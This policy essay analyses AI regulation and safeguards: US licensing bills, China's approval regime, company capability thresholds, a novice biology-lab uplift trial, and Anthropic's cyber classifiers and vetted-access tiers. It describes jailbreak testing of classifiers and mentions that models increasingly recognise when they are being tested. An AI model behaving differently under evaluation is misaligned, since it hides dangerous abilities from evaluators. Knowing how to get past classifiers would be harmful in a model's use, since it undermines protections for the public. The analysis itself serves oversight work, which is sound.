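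Bills that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The November elections produced what many called a "blue tidal wave", according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects more congressional oversight of AI companies and advises them to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress.

The executive branch had meanwhile set up its own framework, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, regards as de facto licensing. As of October, the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

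### Prior approval in China

China has required a form of prior approval since August 2023, when its interim measures on generative AI took effect. A company that offers the public a service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

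A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks the company has to test for, including content that threatens state power or national unity, discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and violations of personal rights. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

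That last figure is a legal limit on false positives, and none of the American bills contains one. But it applies to a set of ordinary questions about subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a model could meet it while refusing every question from a virologist. The 31 risks do not include a separate category for help with biological weapons or hacking. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

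The number of registrations is strong evidence that prior approval need not halt an AI industry. It is weaker evidence about safety reviews, since checking answers to a fixed set of questions is much quicker than finding out whether a model could help someone build a weapon. China's system also confirms one fear of American critics, that a government with the power to approve models can use it to control political speech.

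### What prior approval adds

A licensing agency can refuse a model because its tests turned up something unexpected, whereas a filter or a list of pathogens covers only the dangers its designers knew to look for. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework allows such refusals because it doesn't limit the grounds for them. The Senate bill of 2024 is narrower because it restricts the tests to five kinds of threat. Within those five, though, officials wouldn't have to name the organism or the hacking technique in advance. They would only have to find that the model made an attack substantially easier.

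Licensing also determines what happens when tests neither find a dangerous ability in a model nor rule one out. If the developer has to prove safety, the model stays unreleased. Under the FRONTIER Act it is released, because the Secretary has no basis for an order. The 2024 bill falls in between, since the developer must supply the test results but an official has to conclude that the risk is too high.

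Acting before release matters most for open-weight models because a company can't recall downloaded copies, whereas it can switch off a model it runs on its own computers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act against a model still inside the company if the Secretary knew of the danger. Auditors of the biggest developers would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. A smaller developer without such an auditor could publish its safety report on the same day as the model's weights, too late for an order to prevent the release.

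### Discretion, delay and reach

Critics of licensing worry that officials will have too much discretion. The criticism is fair for the 2023 framework, which states no standard for granting a licence, and stronger for a federal framework that the government keeps secret. The 2024 bill addresses much of it with a baseline, a scoring guide and written reasons, although "sufficiently mitigated" still leaves room for judgement. Emergency powers also leave officials discretion, and an official who must decide within days whether a risk is "imminent" has less evidence than one with 90 days and a set of test results.

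Delay is the more serious drawback. Under the 2024 bill, a first review, a second review and an appeal could take 280 days, counting five days for each notice of a result. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they would nearly triple in size in that time. Even successful applicants would have to wait. If an office reviewed 30 models a year for 90 days each, the delays would total 2,700 days, whereas a provisional order against one model under the FRONTIER Act would delay it by at most 45 days. The difference would be smaller if companies did their own final tests during the review. But some of the harm would fall on security teams waiting to use a better model to find and patch flaws, whom Toner's adaptation buffer is supposed to help.

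Whether licensing protects large firms from competition depends on who needs a licence. The 2024 bill's compute threshold would have exempted most startups, but a new company just above it would have faced the same review as Google, with fewer lawyers and perhaps only one product to sell while it waited. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by reserving its heaviest duties for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, though its emergency orders can apply to any developer above the compute threshold.

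Like those in the state laws, the thresholds in all three bills would exclude specialised DNA models trained with far less compute, even though the 2024 bill was written with biological weapons in mind. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, so if better algorithms gave smaller models the same dangerous abilities, only Congress could extend the law to them.

Foreign and open-weight models are the hardest to control. The 2024 bill covered any sufficiently large model that people in the United States could use, and it treated publishing the weights as deployment. It would therefore cover a Chinese company that posts a model online, but American officials have little means of stopping such a company. An order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of a banned model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer,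 its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. Someone who had already downloaded the weights and acted independently could keep using them. The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower still, because it applies to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or similar channel.

A licence can be narrow in some respects and broad in others. The 2024 bill had narrow grounds for refusal, but the Under Secretary's stated power was to prohibit deployment altogether. The FRONTIER Act has a vaguer ground but allows an order limited to certain uses or users. A law could combine the narrow parts of both by requiring a review before release, limiting that review to uplift in biological and cyber attacks, and letting officials withhold only the dangerous functions while hospitals, vaccine laboratories and security teams used the rest.

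## Capability thresholds and the tests behind them

An office that reviews models only for uplift in biological and cyber attacks still has to decide how much uplift is too much and how to measure it. AI companies have worked on both questions since 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Their answers are capability thresholds. Unlike a training compute figure, a capability threshold refers directly to what people fear a model could do. But it is much harder to apply, because measuring what a model enables people to do takes far more work than calculating compute from chips and training time.

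### From a threat to a safeguard

A complete threshold has five parts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has a threshold for known chemical and biological weapons that can serve as an example:

1. **Threat scenario.** A person or small group with a science degree, but no specialist training, wants to make and release a known agent.
2. **Ability.** The model can "significantly help" such people to make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and to use it.
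3. **Test.** Evaluators give the model sets of questions, or watch people attempt a task with and without it.
4. **Cut-off.** Some result on those tests counts as crossing the threshold.
5. **Safeguard.** Anthropic applies classifiers, exempts trusted users from them, keeps looking for jailbreaks, and protects the model's parameters from theft.

The policy describes the scenario, the ability and the safeguards fairly clearly but leaves the test and the cut-off open. Anthropic writes that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it wants developers to argue strongly that their models won't make catastrophic harm by individuals or small teams significantly more likely. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. Although the threshold looks like a rule,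 it therefore works more like one of Kaplow's standards, because the company decides much of what it requires when judging each model.

### How exact the wording is

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets two capability levels. Under it, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states the Critical threshold for hacking, which the table shows beside two of Anthropic's thresholds.

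| Threshold | Operative words | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier | How anyone could safely test it |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber ability | Working zero-day exploits, at every level of severity, for "many hardened real-world critical systems" | How many systems, and how well defended |

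A model meets OpenAI's definition if it can find and build exploits without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when a user gives it only a general goal.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most exact of the three. Anthropic explains in footnotes that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, that the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, and that the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Yet this threshold is probably the hardest to test. Evaluators can give novices harmless exercises, but they can't ask a team of experts to develop a new pandemic agent to see whether the model helps.

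*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, described the High threshold for hacking as vague and the Critical one as extremely high. Because the High threshold depended on "automating" attacks, a model could make human hackers far more effective before reaching that threshold. The commentary expressed only limited concern about misuse of models that a company hosts itself, since small incidents would probably come to light before large ones and the company could then withdraw the model. That expectation is reasonable for most cybercrime but much less reassuring for an infectious agent, where the first successful attack could also be the worst.

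Google DeepMind's framework, revised in September 2025, defines its thresholds for biology and hacking by whether a model's help would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Evaluators therefore have to estimate what the model can do, how often attackers would use it and how much damage would follow. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for a safety margin for uncertainty and measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, which companies propose themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, 2026).

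### When tests can't rule an ability out

Tests sometimes fail to settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. The bills in Congress respond by placing the burden of proof on the developer or the government, and company policies must make a similar choice. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, a model could keep the company's lower standard of safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that came close needed the stricter standard even if nobody had shown that it crossed a threshold.

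Anthropic applied that stricter standard, called ASL-3, when it released Claude Opus 4 the same month. The company had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and similar weapons, but could no longer rule this out. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 for the same reason.

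Whether such caution makes sense depends on what the safeguard costs. Suppose a safeguard would prevent $100 million of expected harm if the model is dangerous, and would cost legitimate users $1 million either way. It is worth applying if there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. Withholding the whole model instead, at a cost of $50 million to its users, would be worth it only if that chance were above 50%. Anthropic's classifiers covered a small range of subjects, so much weaker evidence was enough to justify them than would have been needed for a ban on release.

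The drawback of a "cannot rule out" threshold is that it covers more models as tests become less able to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. For years, companies could point out that their models scored below experts on biology questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 was outperforming 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but it means the company can no longer use the easiest argument that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to recognise when they are being tested, so evaluators can miss dangerous abilities. If these trends continue, a threshold could eventually cover every leading model without any change to its wording.

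Anthropic has had a similar problem with its threshold for automated AI research. In February it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

OpenAI reached the same position on hacking in August 2026. After several days of internal evaluations, it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. OpenAI moved work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted network access, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. These measures first affected the company's own staff and testing partners. The finding did not amount to a ban, since OpenAI has since released Astra models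 to the public.

The companies that write these thresholds can also change them. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, and the fourth revised the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as current on December 2. The February version separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it can't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't, because the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones stopped while others continued. That is a real problem, but the separation means that crossing a threshold commits the company to less than the strongest safeguards in its own table. Readers can compare the published versions, but they can't tell from the wording alone whether a change corrects a poorly targeted threshold or loosens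 one that a model was about to cross, which is one reason to want outside assessors.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Thresholds for known weapons depend on whether a model helps people do laboratory work, but most tests measure what a model can answer on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help in the laboratory. From late June to late August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

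The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The tasks represented the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, though participants made only a harmless type used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

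The main measure was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The table gives the results and what people had expected.

| | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |
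| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters for all three tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

Of the three differences, only the one among regular attenders was statistically significant. The AI group still got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

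The trial is good evidence against the large effect that the forecasters expected, but it can't show that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Participants may not have got the most out of the models. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model work out what had gone wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Blocked answers probably don't explain the weak result, because the researchers used versions of the models without safety classifiers.

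*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a study in which 57 novices did written questions, multiple-choice tests and coding tasks in biology on a computer. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without. A company that relied only on such tests would have expected far more uplift than Hong and colleagues found in the laboratory.

The laboratory trial included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released under stricter safeguards about a month before the trial began. The result suggests that novices would have gained less from the model than the company feared. But Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, about nine months after the release. A company that waited for proof would have left the model without the extra safeguards for those nine months, or kept it off the market.

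One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, described this mismatch as a general problem. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and AI companies launched four new leading models while it ran. The organiser proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run before each release. This would work only if companies could tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once people have downloaded its parameters. The organiser also advises companies to build safeguards before trials show a need for them, partly because using safeguards early gives companies time to reduce false positives.

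### How far the trial applies to newer models

Most participants' work relied on models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. By December 2026, OpenAI had moved on to Astra, and Anthropic to its Mythos and Fable models.

Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to find the participants' mistakes. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces from a set before assembling them. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and the original study counted 56 of those requests as correct. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many had requested several pieces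 and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 33 used the right pieces, only 29 of those also used a suitable method, and 12 succeeded.

These numbers change which cause of failure looks most likely. If 56 people had started correctly and 12 had succeeded, the success rate at the bench would have been 21%, and lack of manual skill would have looked like the main obstacle. But only 29 started correctly, so the rate could be as high as 41%. Those 29 may have been generally more able, so better advice would not necessarily have brought the others up to that rate. Still, many participants failed at a step that needed no manual skill and on which the models often gave bad advice.

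Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. Jia, Bostock and Mak, also from SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026). They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak protection.

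The 5.2% success rate is therefore an unreliable estimate for models released more than a year later. Greater uplift is only a forecast, however, and novices with better advice on choosing DNA would still have to master the other steps. The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask them to combine the steps into one project. Even a much higher success rate would not show that a novice could produce a weapon alone.

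### Simulated attacks on computer networks

Hacking is easier to test realistically because the whole attack takes place on computers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Riegler and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

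Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker doesn't need a reliable tool if failed attempts have few consequences. At a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, a failed attempt might alert defenders and make later attempts much harder. Simulations are therefore most informative when they include defenders who react.

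Completing the simulation also falls some way short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires exploits for many hardened real-world systems. But models have kept improving. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 by June, and in August OpenAI reported "significant advancements" in Astra's hacking ability. So a result from April is a lower bound on what the best models could do in December.

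Defenders can use the same ability. A security team could have a model attack a copy of its network and then repair the weaknesses it found, so safeguards on a model that passes the test can also delay defensive work. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a six-week delay for its latest model so that researchers could develop new protections. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January. Security teams must wait for the model as well as criminals. METR's advice to build safeguards early was partly meant to prevent such delays.

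Riegler and colleagues also found that the ability to attack computers can come more from the software built around a model than from the model itself. A threshold based on testing the model alone could therefore miss a dangerous combination. But building that software takes skill and time, and limits on the strongest models deny attackers an easier route in the meantime. Riegler and colleagues call such limits "necessary but not sufficient". If defenders use the delay to find and patch flaws, as in Toner's adaptation buffer, even a limit that attackers eventually get around can prevent harm.

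### A classified threshold for hacking ability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability and decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, leads the group, and the NSA's director makes the final decision after consulting other officials. The order has no equivalent test for biology.

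The same officials had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes how it would work:

- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would be covered.
- It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

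The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* presents the review as an "early look" that would make the government more aware of security risks. The 2024 Senate bill was much stricter, allowing a first review to last 90 days and end in a ban.

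The order also uses the threshold to help defenders. It directs agencies to make cybersecurity tools, including covered models, easier to obtain for state and local authorities and for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A clearinghouse run with industry would check newly found vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. Most thresholds trigger restrictions, but this one can also give some defenders access before the general public.

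Lawyers doubted from the start that the framework would remain voluntary in practice. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues pointed out in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that companies that stayed out might be less likely to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. The 60 days ended on August 1, but the resulting framework, which Conner regards as de facto licensing, was still unpublished in October. The order's disclaimer also did not stop the government from using other powers, since the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on two Claude models the same month.

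There are good reasons to keep the test itself secret. If developers could see the questions, they could train a model to do well or badly on them, and the score would be a poor measure of its real ability. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from detailed tasks which weaknesses worry American officials most.

These reasons are much weaker for the cut-off. Ropes & Gray note that developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and that the public has no chance to comment on the criteria. Foreign developers would have to submit their models to an American intelligence agency, which would judge them against a standard the developers can't read. Officials could also move a secret threshold without outsiders noticing, so if fewer models were covered, outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become less dangerous or the government more lenient.

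The NSA could publish a description of the ability it looks for, as OpenAI does, along with the procedure and the number of models covered, and keep only the tasks classified. This would follow Diver's distinction between rules for the public, which need to be clear, and instructions for officials, which need not be. A company that misjudges whether its model meets the threshold loses little while the only consequence is a voluntary review of at most 30 days. The case for publishing the threshold becomes much stronger if contracts, early access for defenders or permission to release a model come to depend on it.

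## Classifiers and vetted access for cybersecurity work

A company whose model is very good at hacking can block the requests that worry it most, and lift those blocks for people after checking their identity and purpose. Anthropic has done both with its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that secure important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On June 9 it released the successor under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that block many requests about hacking, and Claude Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

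When one of Fable's classifiers blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. This makes a false positive less harmful. Suppose Opus gives a legitimate user 80% of the value Fable would have given and is no use to attackers. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and 1% of legitimate ones would then do more good than harm if an average misuse did at least about 20 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. If the filter refused requests outright, the misuse would have to do 101 times as much.

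Dianne Penn, a manager at Anthropic, said the company wanted people with other uses for the model to have it as soon as possible while work on general cyber uses continued, Claims Journal reported. Broadly blocking cybersecurity uses allowed Anthropic to release the model early for all other uses.

### Four categories of request

A US export order took Fable off the market for the second half of June. After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what the cyber classifiers should and should not block.

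| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; hiding malware from antivirus software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit; penetration testing | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
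| Benign use | Debugging; taking malware apart to see how it works | Allow |

The prohibited category covers techniques that help attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic says defenders regularly use some of them, including ways of evading detection, but it blocks them anyway because they are so common in real attacks.

Much of a penetration tester's routine work counts as high-risk dual use. According to Anthropic, legitimate and harmful requests of this kind differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. McGuire made the same point about the Wassenaar controls. A classifier that reads a conversation can't check whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, so Fable's classifiers block the whole category.

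The list is more precise than the 2013 definition of intrusion software, which covered sandboxes for studying malware. Anthropic counts reverse-engineering malware as benign and improving or debugging it as prohibited. But the harmless demonstrations researchers use to prove a flaw is real would presumably still count as exploit development. The list also gives users a written boundary, which most classifiers lack. However, it describes only what Anthropic intends the classifiers to do, and the company says the classifiers may change.

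### The safety margin

Fable's classifiers also block many requests that Anthropic believes are probably harmless. The company calls this the *safety margin*. For example, a classifier might score each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, with most harmful requests scoring above 60. If the company blocked only scores above 60, it would miss the few harmful requests that look milder. Adding a safety margin by blocking everything above 40 would catch most of those too, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

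The margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so with a wide margin the user reaches material that was unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin for Fable much larger than in any earlier launch, and the classifier it retrained after the export order flags harmless coding and debugging requests even more often.

A large safety margin makes a fairly narrow rule much broader. The four categories list the acts Anthropic wants to stop, but a user's experience depends at least as much on the size of the margin, which Anthropic can change without changing the categories.

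### Flaws that other models can't find

Anthropic does not want to block all searches for vulnerabilities, because defenders need them so much. It argues, as the security community and the US government long have, that defenders generally gain more than attackers when someone finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. So it aims to block only "high-uplift" searches, those for flaws that other widely available models could not easily find. It blocks automated exploit writing separately, because attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or a patch.

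This line moves whenever other companies' models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find Log4Shell before then, when no other tool could, would have helped an attacker a great deal, but finding it today is no help because every scanner detects it.

The reasoning is sound as far as uplift goes, because if an attacker can get the same result from a rival's model, blocking it in Fable mainly hurts defenders. But it also means the least cautious developer can set the limit for everyone. Once one company releases a strong bug-finding model without safeguards, Anthropic should allow the same searches under the rule, and other companies with similar rules would do the same. It's also unclear whether a rival model counts as "widely available" if it has blocks of its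 own.

The rule is even harder to apply. A request to check a program for vulnerabilities looks the same whether the program contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few experts could spot. The classifier can also read the answer, but it would then have to determine whether another model could have produced it. Anthropic can test that afterwards by giving the same code to other models, but this is far too slow for a live conversation. Fable still blocks many searches that the rule is supposed to permit because the safety margin has to cover this uncertainty.

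### Evidence on blocked attacks and false positives

Anthropic's evidence that the classifiers work comes from tests. With the classifiers on, Fable made no progress on the company's hacking evaluations, although the evaluators weren't trying to get around the safeguards. Claims Journal reported that outside testers who did try spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. These are good results for a new safeguard, but they don't show how many real attacks the classifiers have stopped.

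The figures on false positives are weaker. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's statement that Fable handed over to Opus in under 5% of sessions. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US mistakenly called this a false-positive rate of roughly 5%. The figure includes correct blocks, and it covers the classifiers for biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model as well as the one for hacking.

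More importantly, the overall block rate averages over every user, and most people never ask about security. If 2% of sessions concerned security work and Fable blocked all of them, that would add only two percentage points to the rate. The rate could therefore be below 5% even if the model were almost useless to defenders. Defenders would need to know what share of legitimate security requests the classifiers block.

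The practitioner's team found in its own tests that legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more than 5% of the time. Terms central to routine defence, such as "CVEs" (catalogue numbers for known flaws), often triggered them. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* cites similar public reports by security researchers, including Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive research at IBM's X-Force. People who have just been blocked are the most likely to post about it, so these reports can't be used to estimate how often blocking happens. They are consistent with what Anthropic said about its own settings.

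Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that the safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers but unlikely to stop those with time and money. If he is right, the safeguards hinder amateurs and honest professionals more than the state-backed groups that worry governments most. Slowing amateurs still has some value, because there are many more of them.

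The restrictions have not loosened much in later models. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the safeguards on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as conservative and said they "block most cyber work". The company has mostly kept the cybersecurity filter broad and let more people past it. In biology, by contrast, it retrained Fable's classifier to block fewer harmless requests, as *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes.

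### Who gets past the filters

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. The project started with about 50 partners and had about 200 by early June. When adding partners, Anthropic gave priority to essential infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. A separate Cyber Verification Program let vetted security teams use the weaker Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks.

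On October 6 Anthropic combined the two programmes into one with three tiers, all of which include a Mythos model. Existing Glasswing members go into the top tier, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). The table is based on the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main checks | Target for a decision |
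|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Identity, description of the work, basic account security | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Proof of testing experience, background checks, stricter account security | Two weeks, but currently longer |
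| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government | None |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. The account checks matter because vetted accounts are tempting targets for thieves. From December 15, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login. Anthropic also keeps members' data to check for misuse, but exempts some organisations.

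The scheme works much like the American licence exception for cybersecurity exports, because what people may do depends on who they are and whether the system's owner has agreed. Unlike exporters, who decide for themselves whether the exception covers them, Anthropic's users have to apply and wait.

The vetting rules restrict independent experts the most. A freelance bug hunter can join the lowest tier but can't get access to exploit development without an organisation. A small testing firm with neither recognised accreditation nor recent credit for finding a published flaw must be at least a year old and have at least two professionally certified testers. Firms that test their clients' systems need separate approval for each service they sell. People on Anthropic's free plan can't apply.

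Anthropic expects to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake and to keep blocking some legitimate work by approved users. Rejected applicants can try again after seven days, but Anthropic decides each time. Forrester adds that Mythos is expensive, so approval and price together widen the gap between well-funded security teams and the rest.

OpenAI has run a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026. To get fewer blocks on security work, individuals can verify their identity and companies can request access for a whole team. It too excludes anyone who cannot or will not prove their identity.

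### Differential access

Vetted access is one form of *differential access*, a proposal under which developers would arrange access to an AI model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Its supporters complain that developers usually decide on access by asking what a criminal could do with a model, and seldom ask which defenders could use it safely. Defenders then go without the model, while attackers turn to stolen models or to open-weight ones slightly less capable than the best.

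A developer would first assess how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are, and then choose one of three approaches:

- **Promote access** to low-risk abilities, for example by subsidising defenders who wouldn't otherwise adopt them.
- **Manage access** to riskier abilities by checking users and controlling what each can do.
- **Deny by default** for the most dangerous abilities, with access for only a few defenders.

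Defenders would qualify according to how much other people depend on them and how securely they can handle the tool. These two tests often conflict. People depend heavily on a rural hospital or a water company, but it may have no security team, and its login details could easily be stolen. Strict vetting would exclude such organisations, which ransomware gangs like to attack.

One way round this is to give such organisations the results of a model's work without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced this approach in August. Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security, which returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. They can't prompt Mythos themselves, so they can't ask it to write an exploit. A person has to approve each patch. Anthropic is working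 with security companies to build Mythos into their products in the same way.

This control is much narrower than a filter on a general chatbot because it permits only one kind of output, and it reaches organisations that could never pass a background check. However, the service is meant for scanning code the customer owns, and ownership is hard to check when the code is open source and anyone can copy it. A detailed description of an unpatched flaw in popular software would be valuable to an attacker even without an exploit.

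### Why restrictions only buy time

Toner argues for treating restrictions as temporary because the hardware needed for a given level of ability gets cheaper. The first model to reach that level may need a world-class computing cluster, but within a couple of years a similar model can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop. A regulator can keep watching the most advanced models by following the few largest clusters, but to stop everybody from ever reaching a fixed level of hacking ability, it would have to watch more and more people.

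Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner supports short delays to the spread of dangerous abilities and better forecasts of when they will arrive, since both lengthen the adaptation buffer. Much of the work to do in that time, such as training infrastructure operators and planning for recovery after a major attack, doesn't require AI. Toner concedes that the buffer might still be too short, for instance if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

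On this argument, keeping Mythos from the public is worthwhile only if defenders use the time to fix vulnerabilities. Glasswing provides some evidence about whether they do.

### What Glasswing found and what people fixed

Based on a survey of some of the partners, Reuters reports that they found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true figure is at least five times higher. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in the first month, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

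The most detailed public record of fixes covers Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals up to November 2:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models identified | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
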